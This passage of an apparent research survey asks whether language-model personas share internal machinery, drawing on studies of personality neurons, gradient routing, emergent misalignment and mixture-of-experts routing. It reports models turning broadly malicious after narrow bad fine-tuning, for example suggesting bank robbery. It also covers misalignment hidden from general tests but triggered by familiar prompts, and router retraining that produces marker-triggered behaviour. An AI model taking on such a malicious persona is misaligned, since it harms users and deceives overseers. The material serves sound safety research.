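Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that pruning up to 60% of connections could harm fluency, recall or reasoning in ways that coarse benchmarks miss. Even a perfect score after pruning would be at least as consistent with personas sharing machinery as with each owning its own, because their masks keep nearly the same weights. To test for ownership, a study would have to remove the few weights found only in one persona's mask.

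### Neurons linked to personality

Ye and colleagues found the largest differences between masks in feed-forward blocks, which is also where other researchers have looked for personality neurons. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, developed a common way to identify them. They wrote 180,000 questions about everyday situations, about 36,000 for each of the Big Five traits, and had the model answer as someone high or low in the trait. For each neuron $i$ with activation $a_i$, they measured how much more often it was active in one set of answers than in the other:

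$$\delta_i = \Pr(a_i > 0 \mid \text{high}) - \Pr(a_i > 0 \mid \text{low}).$$

They counted a neuron as linked to the high version of a trait if $\delta_i$ was above 10 percentage points, and to the low version if it was below −10. In Llama-3-8B, this gave around 20,000 neurons per trait, or about 4% of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons. Most were in the deeper layers.

These neurons don't necessarily belong to one character. A neuron that is active on 56% of an extravert's tokens and 45% of an introvert's passes the threshold, although it is active about half the time for both, while one at 55% and 46% falls just short. Some neurons separate the characters more clearly. Deng and colleagues describe one in layer 15 that was mostly positive when the model was agreeable and mostly negative when it was disagreeable. But this neuron might respond to words that agreeable people use,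 such as offers of help, and be just as active when a disagreeable character quotes them.

When the researchers steered the model through these neurons, another model rated the results as highly, on average, as those from a detailed personality prompt, so these neurons can influence manner. Steering also slightly lowered most scores on general benchmarks. But the set has no natural boundary, since personality scores rose gradually and fluency declined as the researchers lowered the threshold and changed more neurons. *DPN-LE* reports competitive control of personality by editing only 0.5% of neurons. The number of "personality neurons" therefore depends partly on the method, and none of these selections shows which neurons a character needs to solve a problem.

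### Training a skill into chosen parameters

Finding a skill's parameters after training is difficult. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead choose where the network will store the skill during training. All the parameters can still contribute to a prediction, but training on selected text updates only a chosen region. If the method works, deleting that region after training removes the skill.

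They tested this on a language model with 700 million parameters. During training, they restricted what the model learned from 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 feed-forward neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so other computation had evidently come to depend on them. After brief retraining on web text and then on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. Some knowledge of biology had therefore been confined to those neurons, though the separation was imperfect.

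A smaller experiment comes closer to testing two characters with different aims. The researchers trained an agent to reach diamonds or ghosts on a grid, with a separate subnetwork for each goal. When they ran the diamond subnetwork alone, the agent headed for diamonds.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) separated knowledge more cleanly in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer for Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled, so that it could update any part of the network. After they deleted the Spanish region, the remaining network was about as good at Spanish as if it had been trained on only 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled text.

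In a second model, with 254 million parameters, they used the same method to confine knowledge from Wikipedia's biology articles to one region. After they deleted that region, the model needed 350 steps of further training to recover its knowledge of biology, the same number as a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model whose knowledge of biology was removed after training by a standard method needed only 50. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) uses similar restrictions to confine memorised passages to chosen neurons.

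These experiments show that a transformer can keep a body of knowledge in a small set of parameters and lose most of it when they are deleted, so owned machinery is possible. They don't show that ordinary training produces such machinery, because the researchers chose the parameters, labelled the text and blocked the other updates. Shilov and colleagues estimate that, with this restriction, the biology model needed 5% to 6% more computation to learn everything else equally well.

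One finding suggests how ordinary training could favour sharing. Once the chosen neurons had learned some Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated those same neurons, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. A component that already helps with a prediction reduces the error, which leaves less for other parts of the network to learn. If training on the pirate's sums built an arithmetic circuit first, training on the physicist's text would probably use and improve that circuit too.

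But absorption can happen only if the component is active on both kinds of text. It didn't occur in a comparison system where separate subnetworks handled labelled and unlabelled stories and only one ran at a time. A circuit that is active only when the Assistant speaks couldn't absorb the pirate's arithmetic, so gating circuits by character early on could lead to separate machinery later.

Knowledge that ordinary training has already stored is also hard to move. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), researchers added a removable region to a pretrained model and used gradient masking to direct hazardous biology knowledge into it, but most of that knowledge stayed in the original parameters. After they deleted the region, the model still scored 68.4% on a test of the knowledge. Two further techniques for moving it lowered the score only to 64.3%, measured before a final clean-up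 step.

Researchers could also use gradient routing to check pruning studies. They could train a small model in which only the pirate can use certain arithmetic neurons, then make masks for the pirate and the physicist. If the masks still overlapped by 97%, the same overlap between an introvert and an extravert would be very weak evidence about ownership.

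## Fine-tuning experiments that switch on a misaligned character

Fine-tuning studies train a model until its character changes, then measure how much of the network changed. If a new character appears after a very small change to the network, most of the machinery behind it was probably already there.

The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rates as 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone doesn't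 explain it.

Marks and colleagues explain the result with the persona selection model. A malicious programmer is more likely than a competent, ethical one to write insecure code unprompted, so each example makes the Assistant more like the malicious programmer. If the user asks for insecure code, writing it is no longer evidence of malice, and training on the same examples with such a request added doesn't produce broad misalignment.

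### The toxic persona feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while matching sets of correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

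The researchers ran the models on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and compared the average activity of 2.1 million features in the middle layer. They then steered the models with each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. Ten features gave the strongest control over misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. The strongest of these was the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

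The autoencoder came from the base model, so the feature existed before the fine-tuning. In ordinary web text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) that ask the model to adopt a persona. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of mock bad advice.

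In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering the other way brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misalignment. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

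Fine-tuning also weakens features linked to the Assistant. OpenAI's December 2025 post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the features whose activity fell. The one that fell most is normally strongest at the marker that opens each Assistant reply. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. But subtracting such features from the original model often did little to make it malicious, so weakening the Assistant may not be enough to produce a malicious character.

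The toxic persona feature also seems to affect recommendations more than knowledge. In *Persona Features*, adding it led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. To suggest a Ponzi scheme, the model has to know what one is, and the Assistant presumably uses the same knowledge to warn people about them. This is consistent with the two characters sharing machinery for recalling facts, but *Persona Features* did not trace how either one retrieves them.

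The change was easy to reverse in GPT-4o. After 35 training steps on secure code, only 0.1% of answers were misaligned, and training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. But quick recovery may depend partly on the form of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first saw Qwen2.5-14B recover after about 40 examples of safe financial advice. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched their lengths.

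### The size of a rank-one adapter

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting that still produces emergent misalignment. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they tried models with as few as 500 million parameters and adapters as small as rank one on a single weight matrix. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

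A rank-one adapter consists of two vectors, $a$ and $b$. If the original matrix $W$ receives the input $x$, the adapted matrix produces

$$W'x = Wx + s\,(a \cdot x)\,b,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale. The adapter measures how far the input extends along $a$ and adds a proportional amount of $b$. If the matrix writes to the residual stream, this amounts to steering in one direction, with a strength that depends on the input.

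Nadaf gives the dimensions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model used in several of these experiments, as 48 layers and a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide. A rank-one adapter on a square matrix of that width has

$$5{,}120 + 5{,}120 = 10{,}240$$

parameters. The matrix itself has about 26 million, and the whole network about 14 billion. The adapter is therefore about 0.00007% of the network, or one parameter for every 1.4 million. Even one such adapter in each of the 48 layers would add only 491,520 parameters, or 0.0035%. Feed-forward matrices have one longer side, so an adapter there would be somewhat larger.

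The misaligned model can still write grammatical English, interpret questions and use facts about banks and fraud. An adapter with 10,240 parameters could hardly contain new machinery for all this, since the figure assumed earlier for algebra alone was 100 million parameters, nearly 10,000 times as many. The new character must therefore use machinery that the network already had.

The adapter can't work like a computer program, because it reads one quantity from its input and writes along one direction. Any reasoning with several steps has to happen in the rest of the network. The adapter's parameter count alone doesn't rule out a small new skill, since 10,240 numbers stored at 16 bits each take up about 20 kilobytes, enough for a short program.

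*Persona Features* gives further support from reinforcement learning, where rewarding incorrect answers also produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward score conveys much less information than a written example, and the paper suggests that misalignment is easy to specify because the model may already represent it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

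Many experiments, however, use adapters too large for this argument. A common choice is rank 32 on all seven weight matrices in each layer. If we treat every matrix in Qwen2.5-14B as square, that comes to

$$32 \times 10{,}240 \times 7 \times 48 \approx 110 \text{ million}$$

parameters, slightly more than the assumed size of an algebra circuit. Such a fine-tune might still mainly reuse old machinery, but its size can't show that.

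In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks to test the effect of adapter size. The table shows how often the model gave broadly misaligned answers and how often it wrote insecure code.

| Adapter rank | Broadly misaligned (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
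| 8 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

Training all the weights produced only about 0.3% broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter can't build a circuit for insecure code, so training one activates an existing persona that already writes such code. Training all the weights can build the narrow circuit without activating the persona. On this view, broad misalignment is a sign that training built little new machinery.

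The pattern is not general, though. Smaller Qwen models showed little broad misalignment at any adapter rank, and the 32-billion-parameter model was still misaligned about 22% of the time when the researchers trained every weight on bad medical advice. They suggest that bad medical advice is closer to broad misalignment than insecure code is, so training on it can produce broad misalignment without a small adapter.

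### One direction or several

Soligo and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models trained in different ways develop the same misaligned character. *Persona Features* reports that they computed a direction for misalignment from one misaligned model's answers, using the same subtraction that gives trait directions. Adding it to an aligned model caused misalignment, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. They also found directions for specific kinds of misalignment.

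Results from 2026 suggest that a single direction is too simple an explanation for the misaligned character. Drake and Eberstadt compared directions from models trained on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make unrelated vectors look alike, so they adjusted for this. On their scale, where 1 means the same direction, code and medical advice scored 0.27 and the other pairs scored 0.03 to 0.12. Repeating the code training from different random starts gave directions that scored 0.75 to 0.84 against each other, so random variation between runs can't explain such low scores.

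Nadaf found much more agreement than Drake and Eberstadt did. Three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-14B had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. The two studies correct for chance resemblance in different ways. Nadaf's models also all used adapters, while three of Drake and Eberstadt's four directions came from models with every weight trained. How much the misaligned characters have in common may therefore depend on the measure and the training method.

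Nadaf also looked for the persona in the model before any fine-tuning. The model read the same answers after a description of a reckless speaker and after a description of a careful one, so the answers' content could not explain the differences in activations. These differences gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, and the subspaces overlapped substantially. Adding the persona subspace to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random vector had no such effect.

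Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random one left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have kept it from playing any reckless adviser. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may arise in other ways, or removal at that stage may be a weaker intervention.

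Training can also produce misalignment despite attempts to block a persona. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes at one layer to prevent misalignment, but about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes through the financial advice data. Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from its persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. They think training overcompensated for the steering. If training can produce similar behaviour in several ways, the toxic persona feature is unlikely to be the only trigger, although each way could still activate the same later circuits.

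The misaligned character may also be inconsistent. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the possibility that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep its personas distinct and stable. In that case, some of the harmful behaviour would come from this damage rather than from the model adopting a misaligned character.

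### Whether the villain owns what the change activates

A tiny adapter shows that training added little, but it doesn't show which characters already used the machinery it activates. Before fine-tuning, the network might have learned circuits for scheming from stories about villains and used them only for those characters. A single direction could then give the misaligned Assistant access to those circuits, much like the gateway features that Beckmann and Butlin describe.

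In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far the head's output in that copy moved the original model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one head being in all three top fives would be less than one in a thousand.

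They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model while the copy wrote its answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, with random heads from the same layers as a control.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
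| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The answers stayed coherent, and the three shared heads were partly interchangeable between copies. These results come from only nine prompts, but they suggest that different bad advice changes behaviour through some of the same heads. The study doesn't show what those heads do when the original model plays the Assistant or a physicist, so they might help every character or matter mainly for reckless ones.

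One of Nadaf's experiments suggests that the misaligned Assistant and the villains a user requests depend on some of the same structure. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing a set of weight directions that the misaligned models had in common. A score for how readily the model could depict a capable bad author on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50. When the restriction covered random directions instead, the score was 9.56. This result is compatible with machinery shared across personas, but also with machinery that belongs to villains as a group.

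Drake and Eberstadt's transplant experiments give some evidence that the misaligned character is not fully separate from the Assistant. Adding a persona direction to the base model mainly made its text incoherent. In a post-trained model, a transplanted direction produced broadly misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The misaligned character may therefore depend on question-answering skills that the model learned as the Assistant. But the base model gave some coherent misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code, so the dependence is at most partial.

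Context can also determine whether the misaligned character appears. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that later training on harmless data can hide misalignment from general tests but leave it intact on prompts that resemble the original training data. This is good evidence that a model can express a character only in certain contexts, but it doesn't show that context also controls access to reasoning skills.

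Most of these evaluations would miss such a difference because they use short answers to open questions. Haseeb and Tahir limited answers to 600 tokens, as did *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). A model can put "rob a bank" on a list without working out how to do it. If villain personas had their own machinery for long plans, these tests would rarely require it.

The experiments on reasoning models in *Persona Features* come closer to testing whether personas share the machinery behind a model's capabilities. After reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers, o3-mini sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. It could evidently reason at some length while adopting another character, but the paper measured how badly it behaved, not how well it reasoned or which circuits it used.

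Ordinary misalignment scores don't separate malice from a general loss of capability, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes. Its benchmark therefore reports capability alongside misalignment and compares each harmful fine-tune with a harmless one.

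## Routing studies of mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its feed-forward weights unused on any one token, and researchers can record which ones it uses. If a model's physicist persona and ten-year-old persona relied on different weights for algebra, this record might show it without a probe or an autoencoder. But the evidence so far suggests that the experts don't correspond to anything as coherent as a persona. A brief search found no study comparing routing between two personas on the same task text.

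### How a router selects experts

An ordinary transformer layer has one feed-forward block. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with $E$ separate blocks, called experts, and a router. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the standard formulas. The router multiplies the token's activation $x$ by a matrix $W_r$ to get one score per expert, and a softmax turns the scores into weights, with $g_i(x)$ as the weight of expert $i$:

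$$g(x) = \text{softmax}(W_r x).$$

The layer then runs only the $k$ experts with the highest weights. If $\mathcal{T}$ is that set, the output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

For each token, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs 4 of 32 experts in each layer, and OLMoE-1B-7B, an open research model, runs 8 of 64. In both, the average expert processes 12.5% of tokens. The router in each layer selects experts separately for every token, so gpt-oss-20b makes 24 selections per token, one per layer.

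Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two, and their scores for a token are 2.0, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.3. The weights are 0.43, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.08, so the layer runs the first two experts. Suppose also that playing a child adds a direction $v$ to the residual stream. If we ignore the rescaling that usually comes before the router, this adds the same amount, $W_r v$, to every token's scores. If the shift raised only the third expert's score, by 0.2, that expert would score 1.6 and replace the second. Lasy and colleagues call an expert's distance from the selection threshold its routing margin, and the third expert's margin would go from −0.1 to 0.1. The same shift would not change which experts run on a token where the third expert was far behind.

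Without some correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Developers therefore often add a load-balancing loss. For a layer that runs one expert per token, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LB}} = E \sum_{e=1}^{E} \bar{p}_e \, \bar{z}_e,$$

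where $\bar{p}_e$ is the average weight of expert $e$ over a batch of training text and $\bar{z}_e$ is the share of tokens it processes. If all experts have equal weight and equal use, the loss is 1. If one expert takes every token with full weight, the loss is $E$. Nothing in these formulas assigns a subject or a character to an expert. As ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts*, specialisation emerges through training, not design.

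Some models, such as DeepSeek-V3, also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router selects. With a shared expert $S$, the output becomes

$$y = S(x) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

A shared expert runs for every character, which makes it a natural place for anything they all need, such as grammar.

Routing could separate only part of the computation in any of these designs, because every token still goes through the same attention heads and adds to the same residual stream. Some of what distinguishes characters passes through these shared parts. Izawa and colleagues found attention heads that carry a persona's manner in models including Qwen3-30B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Even if the physicist had its own experts for dividing 16 by 2, attention heads available to every character would fetch the terms of the equation, and the result would go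 into the residual stream, where every later component can read it.

### What the experts respond to

Lasy and colleagues tested two hypotheses about how experts specialise in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. The domain specialisation hypothesis is that each expert handles a domain, such as medicine, mathematics or storytelling. Their alternative, the superposed specialisation hypothesis, is that each expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated features.

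They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. For each expert, they estimated how much each feature raised its routing margin, and favoured features that did so mainly on tokens the expert then processed. They assigned each feature to at most one expert. A language model described each feature from the text that activated it most, and the researchers grouped these descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. They then counted how many clusters each expert's top 20 features fell into.

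If an expert handled one coherent domain, its twenty features should all fall into one cluster. Twenty features assigned at random to 50 equal clusters would fall into about 16.6 clusters on average. The experts averaged 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

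A score of 1 is a strict standard, because a broad domain like medicine could fill several of the 50 clusters, though probably not eleven. The random figure is slightly too high if the clusters differ in size, so the experts may be closer to random than the comparison suggests. They seem to have a little thematic coherence.

Two further results point the same way. Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 kinds of source through gpt-oss-20b, including scientific papers, legal text and code. For each expert $E_i$ and source $u$, they calculated

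$$\frac{p(u \mid E_i)}{p(u)},$$

the source's share of the expert's tokens divided by its share of all tokens. A few experts had a strong preference for code or for scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1 or below it. If each source had its own experts, most ratios would be near zero and a few would be very high. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict the router's selections in layer 20. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.28 when they could use only the most active feature of each token and 0.79 when they could use 128. The selection evidently depends on many features at once.

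However, the features don't explain all of the routing. Lasy and colleagues had one language model combine each expert's features into a written description, and another use that description to predict when the expert would run. The predictions scored 0.49 on average for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Predictions from descriptions based only on the most common tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, respectively, and always predicting that the expert would run scores 0.26.

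### Interference, load balancing and persona experts

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations for this mixture of roles. The first is interference, which also limits how heavily features can overlap in superposition. Features that are often active together interfere with each other if they share an expert. Herbs and preprocessor directives almost never appear in the same sentence, so one expert can carry out a separate computation for each with little interference. Training therefore pushes the router to group dissimilar material.

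The second possible explanation is load balancing. A passage is mostly about one subject, so a training batch with only a few passages covers only a few subjects. The load-balancing loss still rewards spreading the batch's tokens evenly over all the experts, so tokens about the same subject have to go to different experts. This explanation requires fairly small batches, but OLMoE's developers used batches of 4 million tokens, enough for 1,000 passages of 4,000 tokens each, which should cover many subjects. The explanation therefore looks weaker for OLMoE, unless the developers calculated the loss over smaller parts of each batch. OpenAI hasn't reported the batch size for gpt-oss.

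Both explanations are reasons to doubt that an expert would belong to one character. A pirate's vocabulary, grammar and interests tend to be active together, so putting them all in one expert would maximise interference. Spreading them across experts that each also handle something unrelated, such as tax law, would cause less. Load balancing has a similar effect. In either model, a character that used an expert on every token would have to supply an eighth of all the text to give that expert its average share of tokens. Pirates supply far less than that, so an expert reserved for them would be almost unused. The Assistant writes nearly all the text during post-training, so it could fill several experts. But if developers keep the load-balancing loss at that stage, it pushes the Assistant's tokens across all of the experts, including any that other characters use.

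This is an inference, because Lasy and colleagues varied the text but not the speaker. Their results are also compatible with two weaker kinds of separation. A character might have a typical combination of experts without having its own expert, since there are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from the 32 in each layer. And if one expert carries out several unrelated computations, the pirate and the physicist could use it for different ones. Finding that two characters use the same experts is therefore only moderate evidence that they share machinery.

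### Experts that control behaviour

Lasy and colleagues discuss three other studies, all from 2026, that found experts with apparently clear roles. One group removed half of a model's experts and kept most of its coding performance. Another found experts that run more often on particular languages, and a third could reliably turn a model's refusals on or off by disabling a small set of experts. If a few experts can change whether a model refuses, perhaps a few could also determine which character it plays.

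*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) provides more detailed evidence from a small research model with about 80 million parameters. Steering the router towards an expert linked to time raised the probability of words like "before" and "after" by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Blocking an expert linked to places lowered the probability of place words by 23%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. But each layer of this model has 1,024 tiny experts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, so they have less room for unrelated roles than the experts in gpt-oss-20b. Even so, the researchers judged only about 15% of the tiny experts to be clear specialists.

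These findings are compatible with superposed specialisation. Lasy and colleagues point out that the findings show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but don't show that this is all it does. An expert that often runs on Spanish text may still run mostly on other inputs.

An expert that controls a behaviour need not hold the capability behind it. A model that refuses to explain something may well contain the knowledge needed to explain it. The expert that causes the refusal might only add a direction to the residual stream that means "decline", and later layers would then produce the refusal. Disabling that expert would restore the explanation, so the knowledge must be stored elsewhere in the model.

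The same could happen with the equation 4x − 7 = 2x + 9. Suppose the model runs one expert much more often as the child than as the physicist, and disabling it makes the child give the correct answer, 8, instead of 4. The network solved the equation without that expert, so the algebra lies in other components and the expert acts as a gate. If disabling the expert instead made the physicist fail, that would be better evidence that it contributes to the algebra, although the failure could also come from one of its unrelated roles. Researchers would need to measure manner and skill separately, for both characters, before and after disabling the expert.

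*Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* comes close to showing such a gate. The researchers froze all of OLMoE's experts and retrained only its routers. The model then behaved differently on inputs that contained a particular marker, but kept its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Because the experts' weights hadn't changed, they could already compute whatever they contributed to the new behaviour, and the marker only changed which of them ran. A persona might work the same way, with a sentence such as "You are ten years old" as the marker, but the experiment didn't involve characters.

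### Forcing experts to match tasks

Nandakumar and colleagues proved that a transformer with a single mixture-of-experts layer can store each task in its own expert. They define a task as a set of sentence templates, such as "_ is in _", with a table of facts that fit them, such as Paris and France. One attention head extracts the template, and another extracts the subject. The router selects the expert for that task based only on the template, and the expert supplies the missing fact. Each expert needs to be only large enough for its own templates and facts.

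The proof shows that such a network can exist, but not that training will find it. To test whether it would, the researchers trained one-layer models on sentences about facts from Wikidata, a public database. The sentences covered 50 tasks, each with 5 templates and 200 pairs of names. Ordinary training, with or without a load-balancing loss, produced diffuse routing with no clear match between tasks and experts. A clear match appeared only when the researchers added a loss that rewarded the router for sending each token to the expert they had assigned to its task. For each token, this loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the weight the router gives to the assigned expert.

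Accuracy was similar under all three methods in most settings, so separating the tasks did little harm to this small model's performance. But nothing in training favored separation unless the loss explicitly rewarded it. The gradient-routing experiments led to a similar conclusion about parameters in ordinary transformers. The same loss could presumably produce persona experts if the labels marked characters instead of tasks. Ordinary training doesn't include such a loss, which is one reason not to expect persona experts in ordinary models, although results from one layer and artificial sentences may not carry over to large models.

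### Personalised and misaligned models

The closest study to a comparison between personas is about user preferences. In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B to follow instructions about style, harmlessness, level of detail and the user's background knowledge. They trained the routers first, then the experts the routers selected most. To find what had changed, they used a crosscoder, a version of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models. In Qwen3, 157 of 65,536 features belonged almost entirely to the personalised model.

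For each feature, the researchers then looked for the expert whose use rose most when the feature was active. One feature in Qwen3 tracked how much the audience already knew, and 52% of the tokens that activated it went through a single expert in layer 25, while an average expert in this model processes about 6% of tokens. Repeating the search on random subsets of the examples usually led to the same experts, with a stability score of 0.81 out of 1. In the original model, boosting the experts linked to a type of preference also moved predictions closer to those of the personalised model than boosting random experts did.

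Islam and colleagues conclude that different preferences have distinct routing paths, citing a distinctiveness score of 0.94. The score measures how rarely two features lead to the same expert. With one expert per feature and 128 to choose from, random assignment would score about 0.99, so 0.94 does not indicate unusual separation. The stability and boosting results are better evidence that these preferences affect routing.

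The results provide little evidence about skill. In Qwen3, 82% of the personalised features were active mainly on the system message, which contains the preference, rather than on the reply. The model may therefore use special experts to process an instruction such as "explain this to a beginner" and its usual experts to work out the explanation. The study also compares the original weights with fine-tuned ones, whereas two personas of one model have the same weights.

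Researchers have also tested whether mixture-of-experts models develop emergent misalignment. If training on a narrow task changed only the experts that handle it, the rest of the model might keep its usual character. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* offers some support for this. It compared gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral after training on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. The sparser models, which run a smaller fraction of the network on each token, showed less broad misalignment. But the three models come from different developers and differ in many other ways, so something other than sparsity may explain the trend.

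Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds, and compared each result with the same model trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B, both mixtures of experts, became broadly misaligned both times. They conclude that size matters more than architecture. But every open model they tested above 200 billion parameters was a mixture of experts, so we can't tell how a dense model of that size (one that runs all its weights on every token) would have behaved. At the least, a mixture-of-experts design does not reliably confine a bad character to the task that produced it.

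That is not surprising, since Schreiber and Goldstein's adapters changed the attention layers as well as the feed-forward ones, and every token passes through attention. Neither finding shows which experts ran while the model was misaligned, but the timing of the changes during training could help researchers find out. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40, before it showed significant misalignment. Routing changes up to step 8 would mostly reflect the coding task, while changes that appeared later on unrelated questions would be more likely to reflect the new character.

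### Measuring whether two personas route differently

A direct test would hold the text constant and change only the character. Researchers would write out one solution, such as "2x = 16, so x = 8", and run it through the model after two instructions, one to be a physicist and one to be a ten-year-old. Because the model reads the solution instead of writing its own, differences in the solution's wording can't affect the routing.

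For each persona $p$ and layer $l$, the expert-use distribution over the $T$ tokens of the solution is

$$f^{(l)}_{p,i} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathbb{1}\big[\,i \in \mathcal{T}^{(l)}_{p,t}\,\big]}{k},$$

where $\mathcal{T}^{(l)}_{p,t}$ is the set of experts that run on token $t$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if expert $i$ is in that set and 0 if not. The values for a layer add up to 1. Islam and colleagues use the same formula to count how often a tuned router selects each expert. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures how far apart two such distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

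$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q).$$

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no expert in common. Suppose a layer has four experts, and the physicist uses them in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while the child uses them in the proportions 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The divergence is then about 0.017.

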